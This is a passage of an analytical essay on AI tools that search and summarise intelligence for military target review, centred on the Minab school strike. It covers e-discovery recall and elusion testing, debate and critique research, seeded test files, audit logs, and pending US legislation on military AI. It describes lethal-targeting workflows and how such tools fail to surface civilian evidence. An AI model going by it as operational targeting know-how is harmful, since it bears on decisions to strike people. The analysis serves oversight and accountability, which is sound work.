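If the tool finds no contrary evidence, the lawyer should see the questions it used, the data stores it searched and the dates of the search, because the result can mean either that no such evidence exists or that the tool searched in the wrong place.

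This search will raise many false alarms. Most buildings in a town have signs of civilian life nearby, and an enemy who learns about the procedure could post pictures of toys outside a real barracks. If an analyst needs ten minutes to assess the results for each target, a thousand targets would take about 167 hours, so it makes sense to rank the results by how much they would matter if true and start with fixed buildings where the evidence is old.

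*Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes the Collateral Concern Check, a tool Palantir had demonstrated by June 2025. It searches data sets for schools, hospitals, housing and other civilian places within a set distance of a proposed target. The data always include the global no-strike list. A commander's staff choose the other data sets, the distance and the number of times the check runs.

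The company acknowledges that the no-strike list can be out of date. Its engineers suggest adding phone locations, social media, and reports from news organisations and aid workers, much of which staff can't review manually in time. In a related tool, an AI model proposes signs of civilians for the user to confirm or reject. This is the vendor's description of its own product, and it doesn't show how often the check finds civilian buildings missing from the list.

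The value of such a check depends on its settings. At Building 27, the civilians are inside the target, so a search for neighbouring schools could miss them.

### What changed after Minab

Almost everything the public knows about the changes made after the strike on the school comes from Bloomberg. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) relays Bloomberg's report directly. 72news.ru's *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране* takes it from the Russian agency RIA Novosti, which cites Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times article on the "kill chain" also appears to be Bloomberg's work, since NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* credits Bloomberg with the same findings, sometimes in almost the same words. These articles therefore count as one source, although Bloomberg's reporters spoke to many people.

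According to that reporting, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. Central Command also added more public data on civilian activity and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

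A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the new review looks for factors that would "disqualify a target" and has already caught some anomalies. This is close to the second search described above. The anomalies could be anything from mistyped coordinates to occupied schools, and the person gave no figure for what the review had missed.

The changes address the right weaknesses. A school with a website and a painted playground should be easy to identify from public data, if the tool draws on the relevant pages and images. But The Yeshiva World reports that Maven cannot correct the authoritative databases. An analyst still has to get the entry changed, or the old label may reappear in the next target list. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry about another such error.

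Central Command would also need a rule about who can proceed after a warning, since officers reportedly went ahead despite messages that the target intelligence was old.

### AI critics and opposing advocates

A language model could argue the case against the strike as well as list contrary records. In the most relevant experiment, reported in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to write criticisms of summaries. These criticisms helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed, even in summaries that people had written to mislead.

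For Building 27, a critic might object that "recent calls" covers four months and that one of those calls contradicts the rest, which would be very useful to the lawyer. But the critic in the experiment could read the original text. A critic that receives only the 30 returned records can criticize the summary but cannot mention the food log.

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides. Early results were poor. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave people written arguments for two competing answers to hard reading questions, followed by a round of counter-arguments. They reported that people did about as well without any of these arguments.

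Khan and colleagues (2024) had more success in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two models argued about a story that the judge could not read, and a program marked which of their quotations came from the story. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. The verified quotations make this design attractive for target review, because an advocate could not invent the armed guards and present them as a quotation.

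A later study suggests that how much debate helps depends on what the judge already believes. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) found that people judged factual claims better with debate than with a single AI adviser, but that debate helped people with mainstream beliefs more than sceptics. A lawyer who already thinks of Building 27 as a barracks may likewise gain less from hearing the other side.

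Target review is also harder than these tasks. Each reading question had one correct answer in a complete text that both debaters had read. The right answer on Building 27 is probably "unclear", and the text that would settle the question may be in a database that neither advocate can search. Assigning a model to argue against every strike could also train lawyers to ignore it, because it would have to object to sound targets as well. Letting the model report that it has no serious objection would help.

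IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research agency, has funded a tool of this kind for analysts through its REASON programme (Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online). The software is meant to comment on a draft report while the analyst works on it. IARPA's *REASON* describes two functions, pointing the analyst to evidence she has not considered and helping her decide which explanation has the strongest support. A programme description quoted by The Sociable expressly includes contrary evidence in the first function. The programme's manager, Steven Rieber, told DefenseScoop that the comments would also identify strengths and weaknesses in the draft's reasoning.

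IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* explains the need for REASON with the case of Curveball, an informant who fabricated claims about Iraqi mobile biological weapons plants before the 2003 war. Analysts discounted or ignored contrary evidence, and nobody passed the evidence of his fabrications to policymakers. A tool like REASON might have helped with the first failure by showing analysts the contrary reports. Better software for drafting reports would not have fixed the second, which happened after the evidence had been found, much as with the reported Minab messages.

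### How much a second search adds

Suppose that each of two searches misses 20% of contrary records. The share that both miss is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If two searches each miss 20% of the records and their misses are independent, together they miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2). But if the second search misses 70% of the records that the first missed, together they miss 14% (0.2 × 0.7).

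| Out of 1,000 contrary records | Independent searches | Similar searches |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the first search | 200 | 200 |
| Recovered by the second | 160 | 60 |
| Missed by both | 40 | 140 |

These values are invented, but two searches can miss many of the same records even when neither copies the other. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 records are hard to find because they never mention the target or the militia, and that each search misses 80% of those and 5% of the other 800. The first search misses 160 hard records and 40 easy ones, or 20% of the total. The second misses 128 of those 160 and two of those 40. Both searches therefore miss the same 130 records, or 13% of the total, because the same records are hard for both to find.

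A third search of the same kind would still miss about 102 of the hard records. Each additional copy of the same tool therefore finds fewer new records, while more statements that a check found nothing are added to the file. Those statements could make the lawyer more confident even though the risk of missing contrary evidence has fallen only slightly.

### What makes checks independent

Consulting different data sources helps most, because a program cannot find records in sources it cannot access. A recent photograph of the Minab school would have helped more than further searches of the targeting database. For Building 27, a call to the aid agency might settle the question, but it could also reveal the force's interest in the building.

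A second language model is a weaker check on the first than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. The study did not test searches of intelligence records, but its results are a reason not to assume that ChatGPT would catch what Grok missed.

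Replacing the model in Maven also leaves most of the system unchanged. Defense One notes that the parts that combine data existed before language models. If the combined record of a site wrongly labels it "barracks", two models given that record would both receive the same wrong label. Running a keyword search alongside a dense search may provide a more independent check than adding a second model, because the two searches fail on different records.

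A human team can be independent if the force lets it work separately. Its members should form their own questions before they read the nominating analyst's summary, and someone other than the officer in charge of producing targets should assess their work. The Pentagon's civilian-harm staff could have filled this role before Minab if it had been large enough and included in the planning.

The lawyer also needs the right to see the raw sources, since otherwise she has to rely on the people whose work she is checking. If a record could expose an informant, an officer with the necessary clearance could read the original for her and answer specific questions about its date, its origin and anything in it that disagrees with the summary.

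Finally, she needs a right to delay, though delay can be dangerous. David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the Afghanistan war, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that restrictive rules had made the United States miss a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and that approving a target in Syria in 2015 could take more than 45 days. He also doubts that tools for checking on civilians would suit a war with China, where he expects thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day.

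His objection is much stronger for a leader in a moving car than for a building that will still be there tomorrow, so the lawyer's right to hold a target could be limited to fixed ones. She could hold a fixed target for a day when its evidence is old or a contrary record remains unexplained, and the commander could overrule her by signing a written reason. For Building 27, a day would be enough time to fly a drone over the yard.

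## Measuring what a tool leaves out

The 20% miss rates in the last examples were illustrations, because no armed force has published real figures. Civil litigants have had to produce such figures for more than a decade. In a lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents, and a large company may hold millions of emails. Software picks out the emails likely to be relevant, and the company's lawyers may have to show a court that it didn't miss too many.

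### How litigants check their software

First, lawyers who know the case agree on what counts as relevant. They then draw a random sample from the whole collection and label each document without seeing whether the software selected it. Comparing their labels with the software's selections gives an estimate of recall, the share of relevant documents that the software found. If the sample contains 73 relevant documents and the software found 64 of them, estimated recall is 88%.

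In an elusion test, reviewers label a random sample drawn only from the documents that the software rejected. The share of the sample that is relevant is the elusion rate. Multiplying this rate by the total number of rejected documents gives an estimate of how many relevant documents the software missed.

Someone has to read discarded documents, because reading only the selected ones can't reveal what is missing. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this with two collections that have identical selected documents. In one, every discarded document is also relevant. A person who reads only the selected documents can't tell which collection she has. The paper applies this result to searches that supply passages to a language model. An analyst who checks all 30 records returned for Building 27 therefore learns nothing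 about the other 170.

A fuller check also tests the decisions of the people who use the software. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) suggests sampling 400 documents the lawyers chose to hand over, 400 the software selected but a lawyer rejected, and 1,600 the software discarded. An expert labels all 2,400 in shuffled order without knowing which group each came from. A military force could do the same with records included in the summary, records the search returned but the summary omitted, and records the search discarded.

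### How courts came to accept it

In 1985 Blair and Maron asked lawyers and paralegals to search documents about a train accident in the San Francisco Bay Area until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. They had found about 20% on average across 51 requests (their recall). About 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant (their precision), and Grossman and Cormack write that people often mistake such high precision for high recall. A legal adviser who finds nearly every record in a target file useful could likewise wrongly conclude that the file contains most of the relevant evidence.

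In 2011 Grossman and Cormack reported that two software methods worked at least as well as having people read everything, with a small fraction of the effort. Most of the other methods in the government-run trials they drew on did worse. In 2012 a federal court in New York approved machine learning for document review in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026), it was the first court to do so expressly, and it relied on the quality checks planned for the review. Courts in Ireland, England and Australia followed by the end of 2016.

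The Sedona Conference's *TAR Case Law Primer, Second Edition* (2023) records that later US disputes turned to metrics and validation. Courts have been reluctant to set a minimum score. In a 2024 order in litigation against Uber, a California federal court required the disclosure of recall but declined to specify a percentage. Acceptance of the older software doesn't automatically extend to language models. Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (January 2026) reported that no authority had yet declared generative AI a reasonable way to decide which documents to hand over.

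### Results for language models

Early results are promising. *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, 2026) tested Relativity's aiR for Review, a tool built on a language model, on 1,600 documents from a real legal matter. Measured against human reviewers' decisions, the tool reached 89% recall and 85% precision. Its results were more mixed when it sorted documents by issue, a task closer to recognising a sign of civilian use.

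Redgrave LLP, a US law firm, published a larger test in June 2026, with Keeling again as first author. It used 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid industry. A document counted as relevant only if it concerned compliance with US rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. An expert labelled a random sample of 1,000 and found 73 that were relevant.

| | Language-model tool | Older tool with 24 reviewers |
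|---|---|---|
| Recall (95% range) | 87.7% (77.9–94.2%) | 64.4% (52.3–75.3%) |
| Precision | 28.6% | 39.2% |
| Human time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

Cormack and Grossman (2026), who also conducted the 2011 study, reanalysed these data in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* and disputed the comparison. They point out that a document selected by the older tool counted only if a person approved it, while the language model's selections counted without approval. With human approval for both, recall was 64% for the older tool and 59.5% for the language model. Without it, recall was 97.2% for the older tool and 88% for the language model, but the older tool reached that figure by selecting 34,409 of the 45,004 documents.

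Cormack and Grossman hold the trademark on a rival method, so they have an interest in the outcome. According to their analysis, the software in the older workflow showed reviewers nearly all the relevant documents, but the reviewers rejected about a third of them.

The human team's own elusion test had not detected this. *Gen AI TAR* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the team used the standard method to sample the documents it had set aside, and reported 100% recall. The standard test could not detect documents that a reviewer had read and wrongly rejected. In target review, testing only the search discards would likewise miss any record that the summary left out or an analyst dismissed.

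Results were much worse on another task, choosing studies for systematic reviews, which gather all the research on a question. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) found that language models missed more than half of the relevant papers in 46 of 54 tests, and that no model did well on all three collections of papers. A military buyer therefore can't assume that a tool with 89% recall on company documents will do as well on intercepted calls.

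### An elusion test across 250 target files

Suppose a command tests its search tool on 250 target files. The tool forwards 150 contrary records and discards 50,000 records, or 200 per file. Lawyers read a random sample of 1,500 discarded records and find three contrary ones. The reading takes about 15 hours at the speed assumed for Building 27.

Three out of 1,500 is an elusion rate of 0.2%. Applied to 50,000 discards, it implies about 100 missed records:

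recall = 150 / (150 + 100) = 60%

Another random sample might easily have contained one contrary record or six, so the estimate is very uncertain. The standard exact calculation gives this 95% range:

| | Best case | Estimate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elusion rate | 0.04% | 0.2% | 0.58% |
| Contrary records missed | 21 | 100 | 292 |
| Recall | 88% | 60% | 34% |

After 15 hours of reading, the command still can't tell whether its tool finds almost nine in ten contrary records or one in three.

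A supplier could truthfully say that 99.8% of the discards contained no contrary evidence, but the elusion rate is this low because contrary records are rare. A tool that found none of them would discard the other 150 as well, and its elusion rate would still be only 0.5% (250 out of 50,150). Grossman and Cormack give a similar example and conclude that, by itself, elusion "conveys no useful information". Elusion becomes useful when the tester also knows how many records the tool discarded and how many contrary records it found.

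The sample might also contain no contrary records. If the true elusion rate is p, the chance of drawing n records without finding one is about (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 1,500 records, the upper limit is 0.2%, or about 100 missed records. Even a sample with no misses would therefore still be consistent with a recall of only 60%.

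To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 95%, a tester would have to read about 15,600 of the discards and find no missed records, which would take about 156 hours. A cleverer sampling plan wouldn't help much. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that ruling out m missed records among N discards requires on the order of N/m labels, even if the tester chooses each record based on the earlier labels.

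The 60% is also an average over all the files. The 100 missed records could be spread across 100 targets or concentrated in ten, and the test doesn't show which. For a single important building, it is better to read all the discards. Building 27 has 170, five of them contrary. A random sample of 50 would miss all five about 17% of the time, while a lawyer could read all 170 in an hour and 42 minutes.

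### What does not carry over from lawsuits

Contrary evidence is probably much rarer than relevant documents are in a lawsuit. In the Redgrave collection, 7.3% of documents were relevant, while about 0.5% of the records in the example are contrary. Litigants often use a sample of about 385 documents to estimate a percentage to within five points. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for Relativity, warn that estimating recall this precisely requires a sample with 385 relevant documents. A random sample of 385 records from the 250 files would contain about two contrary ones.

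A miss can also matter more in targeting than in civil litigation. US civil procedure requires a reasonable search, proportionate to the needs of the case, and a company can miss a fifth of its relevant emails without changing the result. A decision to strike can depend on one record, so even 95% recall could be too low if the missing 5% includes the only report of a school.

Reviewers also struggle to agree on the right labels. In studies that Cormack and Grossman cite, pairs of professional reviews agreed on only 16% to 35% of the documents that at least one had marked relevant. One expert who labelled documents twice agreed with himself on 60% to 81%. In the Redgrave test, the expert changed ten labels to "relevant" after reading the language model's reasons. Two military lawyers could disagree on whether a new playground near Building 27 is contrary evidence. They could label the sample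 separately and calculate recall from each set of labels, which would at least show how much the result depends on the lawyer.

In litigation, the opposing party can challenge the sample, and a judge can order another. Target files are secret, and no one can request a better test on behalf of the people who live in Building 27. The force could assign the testing to cleared staff outside the command that uses the tool, but it would still be checking itself.

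A militia might change its vocabulary once it learns how the search tool works, whereas most office workers don't write emails to defeat one. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari offer a partial solution, in which testers take records they know to be relevant, generate altered versions and measure how many the search misses. The result covers only the kinds of alteration the testers thought of.

An elusion test can't measure the failure at Minab, because the 2019 note was in an unconnected system and would not have been among the discards. To estimate this kind of loss, a force could choose 50 sites at random, have people gather everything about them from every system and public sources, and measure how much of it the tool could reach.

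### Seeding files with known evidence

Testers can avoid the problem of rare records by adding some themselves. They copy a set of old target files and the surrounding data, insert 100 contrary records, and have analysts and lawyers process the files as usual. Because the testers know how many records they inserted, they don't need to search thousands of discarded records. If 80 of the 100 reach the lawyer, the 95% range for recall is 71% to 87%, much narrower than the range from the elusion test.

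Testers can also follow each seeded record from step to step, checking whether the search returned it, whether the summary kept its meaning and whether the lawyer noticed it. Counts of the records that survive each step could replace the invented values in the earlier step-by-step calculation.

The main weakness of this test is that planted records may be easier to find than real evidence. Someone asked to invent a sign of civilian life may write "children live in Building 27", while a real food log gives only an address and a number of parcels. Planting real records from closed files would be better. The mix of record types also matters, because having few records of one type makes the result for that type imprecise. With 20 records of each of five types, finding 16 of the 20 food logs would give a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 94% for the share of food logs the tool finds. The test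 must run on a separate copy of the database, since a false report left in the live one could affect a real strike.

### Scoring summaries for what they keep

Every result in the Redgrave test was a yes-or-no label. Cameron notes that the test included no summaries or chronologies, and a chronology has no simple answer key. Kelsall and colleagues found that some studies of legal language models scored written answers with measures designed for classification, such as plain accuracy.

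A force could build a partial answer key for each file. Before anyone generates a summary, two lawyers list the facts that it must keep. For the 24 relevant records returned on Building 27, the list might be:

- the trucks appeared on two days in March
- the calls about pay date from February to April
- all four written reports come from one informant
- a man who was probably a soldier said in June that his company had left in May
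- an analyst thinks he likely meant Building 27
- no record places the militia there after April

The misleading summary of Building 27 keeps none of the six facts and adds a claim about armed guards that no record supports. Testers should generate several summaries from the same records, because a model's output can vary between runs, and should report the worst score as well as the average. The score still depends on the lawyers' list, so the summary loses no marks for counting the informant four times if neither lawyer thinks of him.

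### Trials of lawyers with and without the tool

Software that scores well may not improve lawyers' decisions. A force could test whether it does by randomly assigning lawyers to review the same seeded files with or without the tool, under the same time limit. The set should also include files with no contrary evidence, to measure false alarms. The experiment with law students had a similar design, but the students' documents contained no hidden reason to reject the answer.

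A useful trial would need more than a few lawyers. Suppose they notice the contrary evidence in 60% of files without the tool and 80% with it. Reliably detecting that difference takes about 80 reviews in each group. Ten lawyers could do the 160 reviews at 16 files each, but one lawyer's reviews tend to resemble each other, so the trial should be somewhat larger.

In Cameron's account, the researchers showed the Redgrave expert the model's reasons only for documents he had marked "not relevant", so they could not learn whether such reasons would also have led him to change correct answers. No second expert checked whether his changes were right. A military trial could give lawyers well-written reasons for both right and wrong conclusions and count how often each kind changes their minds.

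Civilian institutions have this gap too. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026) reviewed AI in the UK's civil, family and administrative justice systems and found no evaluation of a deployed tool that examined whether human oversight works. Official guidance for those systems treats human oversight as the main safeguard.

### Retesting after each change

Ahmadia and colleagues write that a validation result applies to one configuration of a model and one set of documents. They advise considering a new test if the model, its instructions or the documents change substantially. Maven's switch of models in 2026 would count as a substantial change, and moving to a new country could change the languages and sources of the documents. Because the documents can change, a result could be out of date within months even if the software stayed the same.

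Seeded files make retesting less work, because a program can rerun the searches overnight and count the seeds returned, though people would still have to score the summaries. The developers must not see the final test set, since they could adjust the tool to find those particular records. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that once a failed test has guided a redesign, the same labels can't be used to certify the new version. A force would therefore need several sealed sets and would use one up each time a failed test guided a redesign.

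### Logs that investigators can use

After a bad strike, investigators need to know what the lawyer had in front of her. Saving the final target file isn't enough, because it omits the records that the tool ranked too low. A useful log would keep:

- the question, the user's permissions and the databases searched
- the ranked results, including those below the cut-off
- the model's version, instructions and settings
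- the summary and any warnings exactly as they appeared on screen
- which records the lawyer opened, and when

The force would also have to preserve the underlying records as they stood that day. It should save the summary itself, because a supplier may withdraw the model, and the same model may word it differently on a second run.

For Minab, such a log could show whether a legal adviser reviewed the file and whether the messages about old intelligence reached the legal staff. It could not show whether the adviser understood the messages, since she could open a record without reading it. The log would also gather sensitive sources in one place, so the force would have to restrict access to it.

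### What armed forces are known to do

No public evidence shows that any armed force runs an elusion test, seeds target files, scores summaries for lost facts, or compares legal advisers working with and without a tool. Public evidence also does not show that anyone retests Maven's searches and summaries after each change of language model.

The published results cover object recognition in images, time saved in an exercise, and how West Point cadets used AI advice to identify aircraft.

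Maven may well keep detailed logs. But if the US military really can't tell which strikes used AI, as its spokesperson said after the 2024 strike in Iraq, its records could not support the kind of reconstruction described here.

Armed forces may run some of these tests in secret, but they could still publish the recall estimate, its 95% range and the number of files tested without revealing which targets were in the sample.

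## Directives, bills and contracts that govern these tools

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy in war, Directive 3000.09, requires that weapons allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A program that chooses which records a lawyer reads about a proposed target is not a weapon, so it can influence the decision to strike without falling under the directive.

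### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", in 2012 and last updated it in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although it may help find and track them. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

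A search tool or summariser can fall outside these rules because it is not part of a weapon. Maven gathers data and makes recommendations, people choose a target, and an aircraft drops a bomb that has had its own review. Even if lawyers treated all of this as one weapon system, it would count as semi-autonomous because a person selects the target, so the senior review would not normally apply.

The central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has also never had a clear definition, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out. A commander who approves a strike on Building 27 after reading the misleading summary has exercised some judgement, but the phrase does not specify how much evidence the commander should have seen first.

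### The House proposal to extend it

In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed extending the Pentagon's policy to AI "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* contains the text, which lists systems for operational planning, target development, choosing weapons and recommending attacks. Analysts assemble the file during target development, so the proposal would cover a tool that searches or summarises records for that file.

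Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. He said conventional planning has built-in checks and balances because it involves many people with different expertise. AI may take the same factors into account, but it is almost impossible to see how it reached its answer.

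The word "intended" could leave a gap. A general office chatbot is not designed to influence strikes, but an analyst with access to one on a suitable network could paste in the 30 records on Building 27 and ask for a summary. A rule based on how people use a tool would cover this case more reliably than one based on its intended purpose.

The proposal would give the Pentagon a year to write the new policy, which must cover subjects including testing, training, human involvement, and the ability to trace and audit what a system did. The defense secretary would decide the content, and could meet the requirement on human involvement with a serious second review or with little more than an approval button. Existing programmes could continue in the meantime.

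One item on the list concerns changes to software, models or data. The committee's summary describes it as "rapid revalidation", which suggests retesting the system, but the bill itself calls for procedures for "rapidly fielding capabilities" after such a change, which suggests putting the new version into use. The item would govern changes such as Maven's switch from Claude to other models. A lawyer relying on the new summaries would want the system retested.

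Another section of the same print would speed up the adoption of AI models on the Pentagon's shared platforms. It would require a registry of each system's version history and performance, which could help an investigator find out which model wrote a summary. But it would require measurements of how long it takes to evaluate, authorise, deploy and update a system, not of how much contrary evidence a summariser leaves out.

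### Where the 2027 defence act stands

The National Defense Authorization Act is the defence policy law that Congress normally passes every year. In early December 2026 there was still no 2027 act, so none of the House or Senate provisions described here had become law.

The House passed its version on 22 July. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports the vote as 216 to 212, while MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports it as 219 to 206. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed eight days earlier. Democrats objected to the war with Iran and the level of spending, so the deadlock is little evidence of how much support the AI provisions have.

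After the November elections, committee leaders were still negotiating a joint text, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. The Pentagon still planned to work with Congress in December on powers for a new autonomous warfare command, according to a 3 December memo reported by Defense Daily. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the act's future as uncertain, with Democrats due to take control of both chambers in January. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so supporters would have to reintroduce any left out of the act. Most of the AI bills have Democratic sponsors, who would be in the majority in the new Congress.

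### What the Senate bills would give a reviewer

Senators introduced six bills on military AI in 2026. The bills deal mainly with keeping people in control of force. Just Security compares them section by section, and the table lists the provisions that would matter most to the lawyer reviewing Building 27.

| What she needs | Most relevant proposal | Likely effect on her review |
|---|---|---|
| Time | No bill says how much is enough | None |
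| Information | Kelly: enough about a system's status and "decision logic" to oversee it | Might show her the search question, but not clearly the discarded records |
| Training | Kelly: certification in working with machines, and retraining after updates | Could teach operators what the tool tends to miss |
| Testing | Schiff: tests in settings with a realistic civilian presence | Could reveal that a tool overlooks signs of families |
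| Records | Kelly: target-selection data, decision logic and operators' actions | Could let an investigator repeat the search |
| Escalation | Gillibrand: further human review of uncertain or anomalous outputs | Might flag the intercepted call, but not the missing food log |
| Legality | Schiff: operators assess whether outputs comply with US and international law | Depends on whether the facts in the summary are right |

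The row on escalation shows a weakness that better drafting might not remove. A tool can report low confidence only in evidence it has found, such as the intercepted call, so a vaccination list that it never retrieved would not prompt escalation. Escalation would need a second trigger, such as old evidence or a large number of unread records.

The general duties in Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), appear to cover all of these tools. They apply to any "autonomous weapon system or artificial intelligence capability" that the Pentagon develops, buys or operates. But the detailed requirements mostly refer to "the weapon system", and they apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". A Pentagon lawyer could argue that a summariser has no weapon status to report and that keeping every search result is impracticable.

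The bill's strongest checks also have a narrower scope. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to certify a system and have it retested after a significant software update, but only if the system could select and engage targets without human supervision. The public testing standards would cover AI in autonomous weapons. Replacing the model that summarises target files would not trigger either requirement.

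Kelly's bill would help with evidence in several ways. Operators would have to show regularly that they can identify targets by hand, which would preserve some ability to notice when the software is wrong. They could also report concerns about a system's reliability or interface without fear of reprisal, but it is unclear whether "operators" includes a legal adviser who only reads the system's output.

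It would also create a repository of incidents, modelled on aviation's systems for reporting and learning from near misses. Staff would have to report cases in which AI selected a target contrary to the rules of engagement, even if nobody attacked the target. If an analyst stopped a strike on Building 27 after finding the food log by chance, other commands could learn that the search had missed the log. But a near miss would enter the repository only if somebody noticed it.

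Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would label certain uses of AI "high-consequence". The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs or one of the Pentagon's under secretaries would have to approve each such system in writing after realistic testing. The Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026 Section-by-Section Analysis* (2026) lists lethal targeting among these uses. Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026) describes the category as "lethal targeting support". The word "support" would more clearly include preparing evidence, so the choice of wording could determine whether a summariser needs senior approval.

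Senator Adam Schiff's bill comes closest to the work of a legal adviser because it would require operators to assess a system's outputs against the law. It would also make a named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. According to MeriTalk, it would protect people who report misuse or safety concerns and give them confidential and anonymous channels for doing so. These protections could matter to an analyst who believes a tool is dropping civilian records but whose commander values its speed.

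Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill has the clearest performance standard. It would ban autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human judgement, but the defense secretary could waive the ban in extraordinary circumstances if the weapon's error rate is no higher than a trained person's. A similar standard for AI summaries of evidence would be attractive, but armed forces would first have to measure how often their own analysts leave out contrary evidence.

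Kelly's other proposal, written with the Republican senator Tom Cotton, would require the Pentagon to study how AI affects the people who use it. Such a study could show whether lawyers notice less when they rely on summaries, but the proposal would not give them any new rights in the meantime.

### The Senate committee's text

The Senate Armed Services Committee included much of this material in its draft *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. Senate, 2026), drawing mainly on the sixth bill, by senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Just Security reports that section 1647 covers autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting. It would divide systems into two tiers by risk and set the level of human judgement required for each.

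Staff would train to question and override a system's output. The Arms Control Association adds that covered systems would have to keep records of the data and logic used to select targets, and that the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to ensure that the systems work in realistic conditions. It also notes that the director's office faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. After such a cut, the office might concentrate on drones that choose their own targets and leave document search until later.

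Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI* reports that experts warn workarounds in two of the Democratic bills could weaken them or make them ineffective. The committee's text drops Slotkin's waiver, so its ban is stricter than hers. Just Security raises a larger problem for target files, arguing that the bills pay too little attention to risks that AI introduces before anyone decides to attack.

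The House proposal deals with that stage more directly but leaves most of the requirements to the Pentagon. The Senate text has firmer requirements, but they are designed mainly for the use of force. A joint act that applied the Senate's requirements on records and testing to the House's list of systems would help a reviewer much more than either text alone. It would still need to require records of what the search discarded.

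### The Pentagon's position and the cost in speed

The Pentagon says that it uses AI within existing law and that people make the decisions. It is reasonable to argue that existing law is enough, because the duty to verify a target already applies whatever software staff use. A new statute could add paperwork without making anyone check a recent photograph of the target, and detailed rules written for the tools of 2026 might be outdated by 2028.

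But the general duty to verify targets does not include instructions for staff on using a tool that omits evidence. Commanders could all agree that they must verify a target and still disagree about whether reading a summary is enough. The statement that people decide also leaves open how much evidence they must see, since a person can decide after seeing five contrary records or none.

Bill Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, supports oversight by Congress. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that controls should not constrain AI unnecessarily and cause missed opportunities. He expects it to be hard to loosen restrictions in time as the tools improve. I think this is the best objection to the bills, because a senior approval process designed for missiles could take longer than the useful life of a language model.

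How much a check delays operations depends heavily on when it takes place. Written approval and testing happen once for each version of a system, so they need not delay individual strikes. If testing a new model takes a week, the force can usually keep using the old one meanwhile, losing a week of whatever improvement the new one would have brought.

Escalation adds time to individual targets. If a tool flags 5% of 1,000 targets in a day and each flagged target takes 20 minutes to review, the 50 extra reviews take about 17 hours, or 1.7 hours for each of ten lawyers. A busy command would notice the extra work but could probably manage it. If the tool flagged half the targets, the reviews would take about 167 hours, and lawyers would be tempted to clear the flags without reading much.

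### Civilian-harm policy

Rules about missing evidence would fit naturally in the US policy on civilian harm, which is meant in part to help commanders understand who lives near a target. Just Security reports that the legal and policy frameworks remain intact on paper but have lost most of their resources. This is more precise than earlier accounts, which said the programme ended in 2025.

A lawyer could therefore still cite the policy but might have no civilian-harm specialist to call. The change also matters for software, because somebody has to decide which aid agencies' data a tool should search, and to recognise that a list of food parcels may mean families are living in a barracks.

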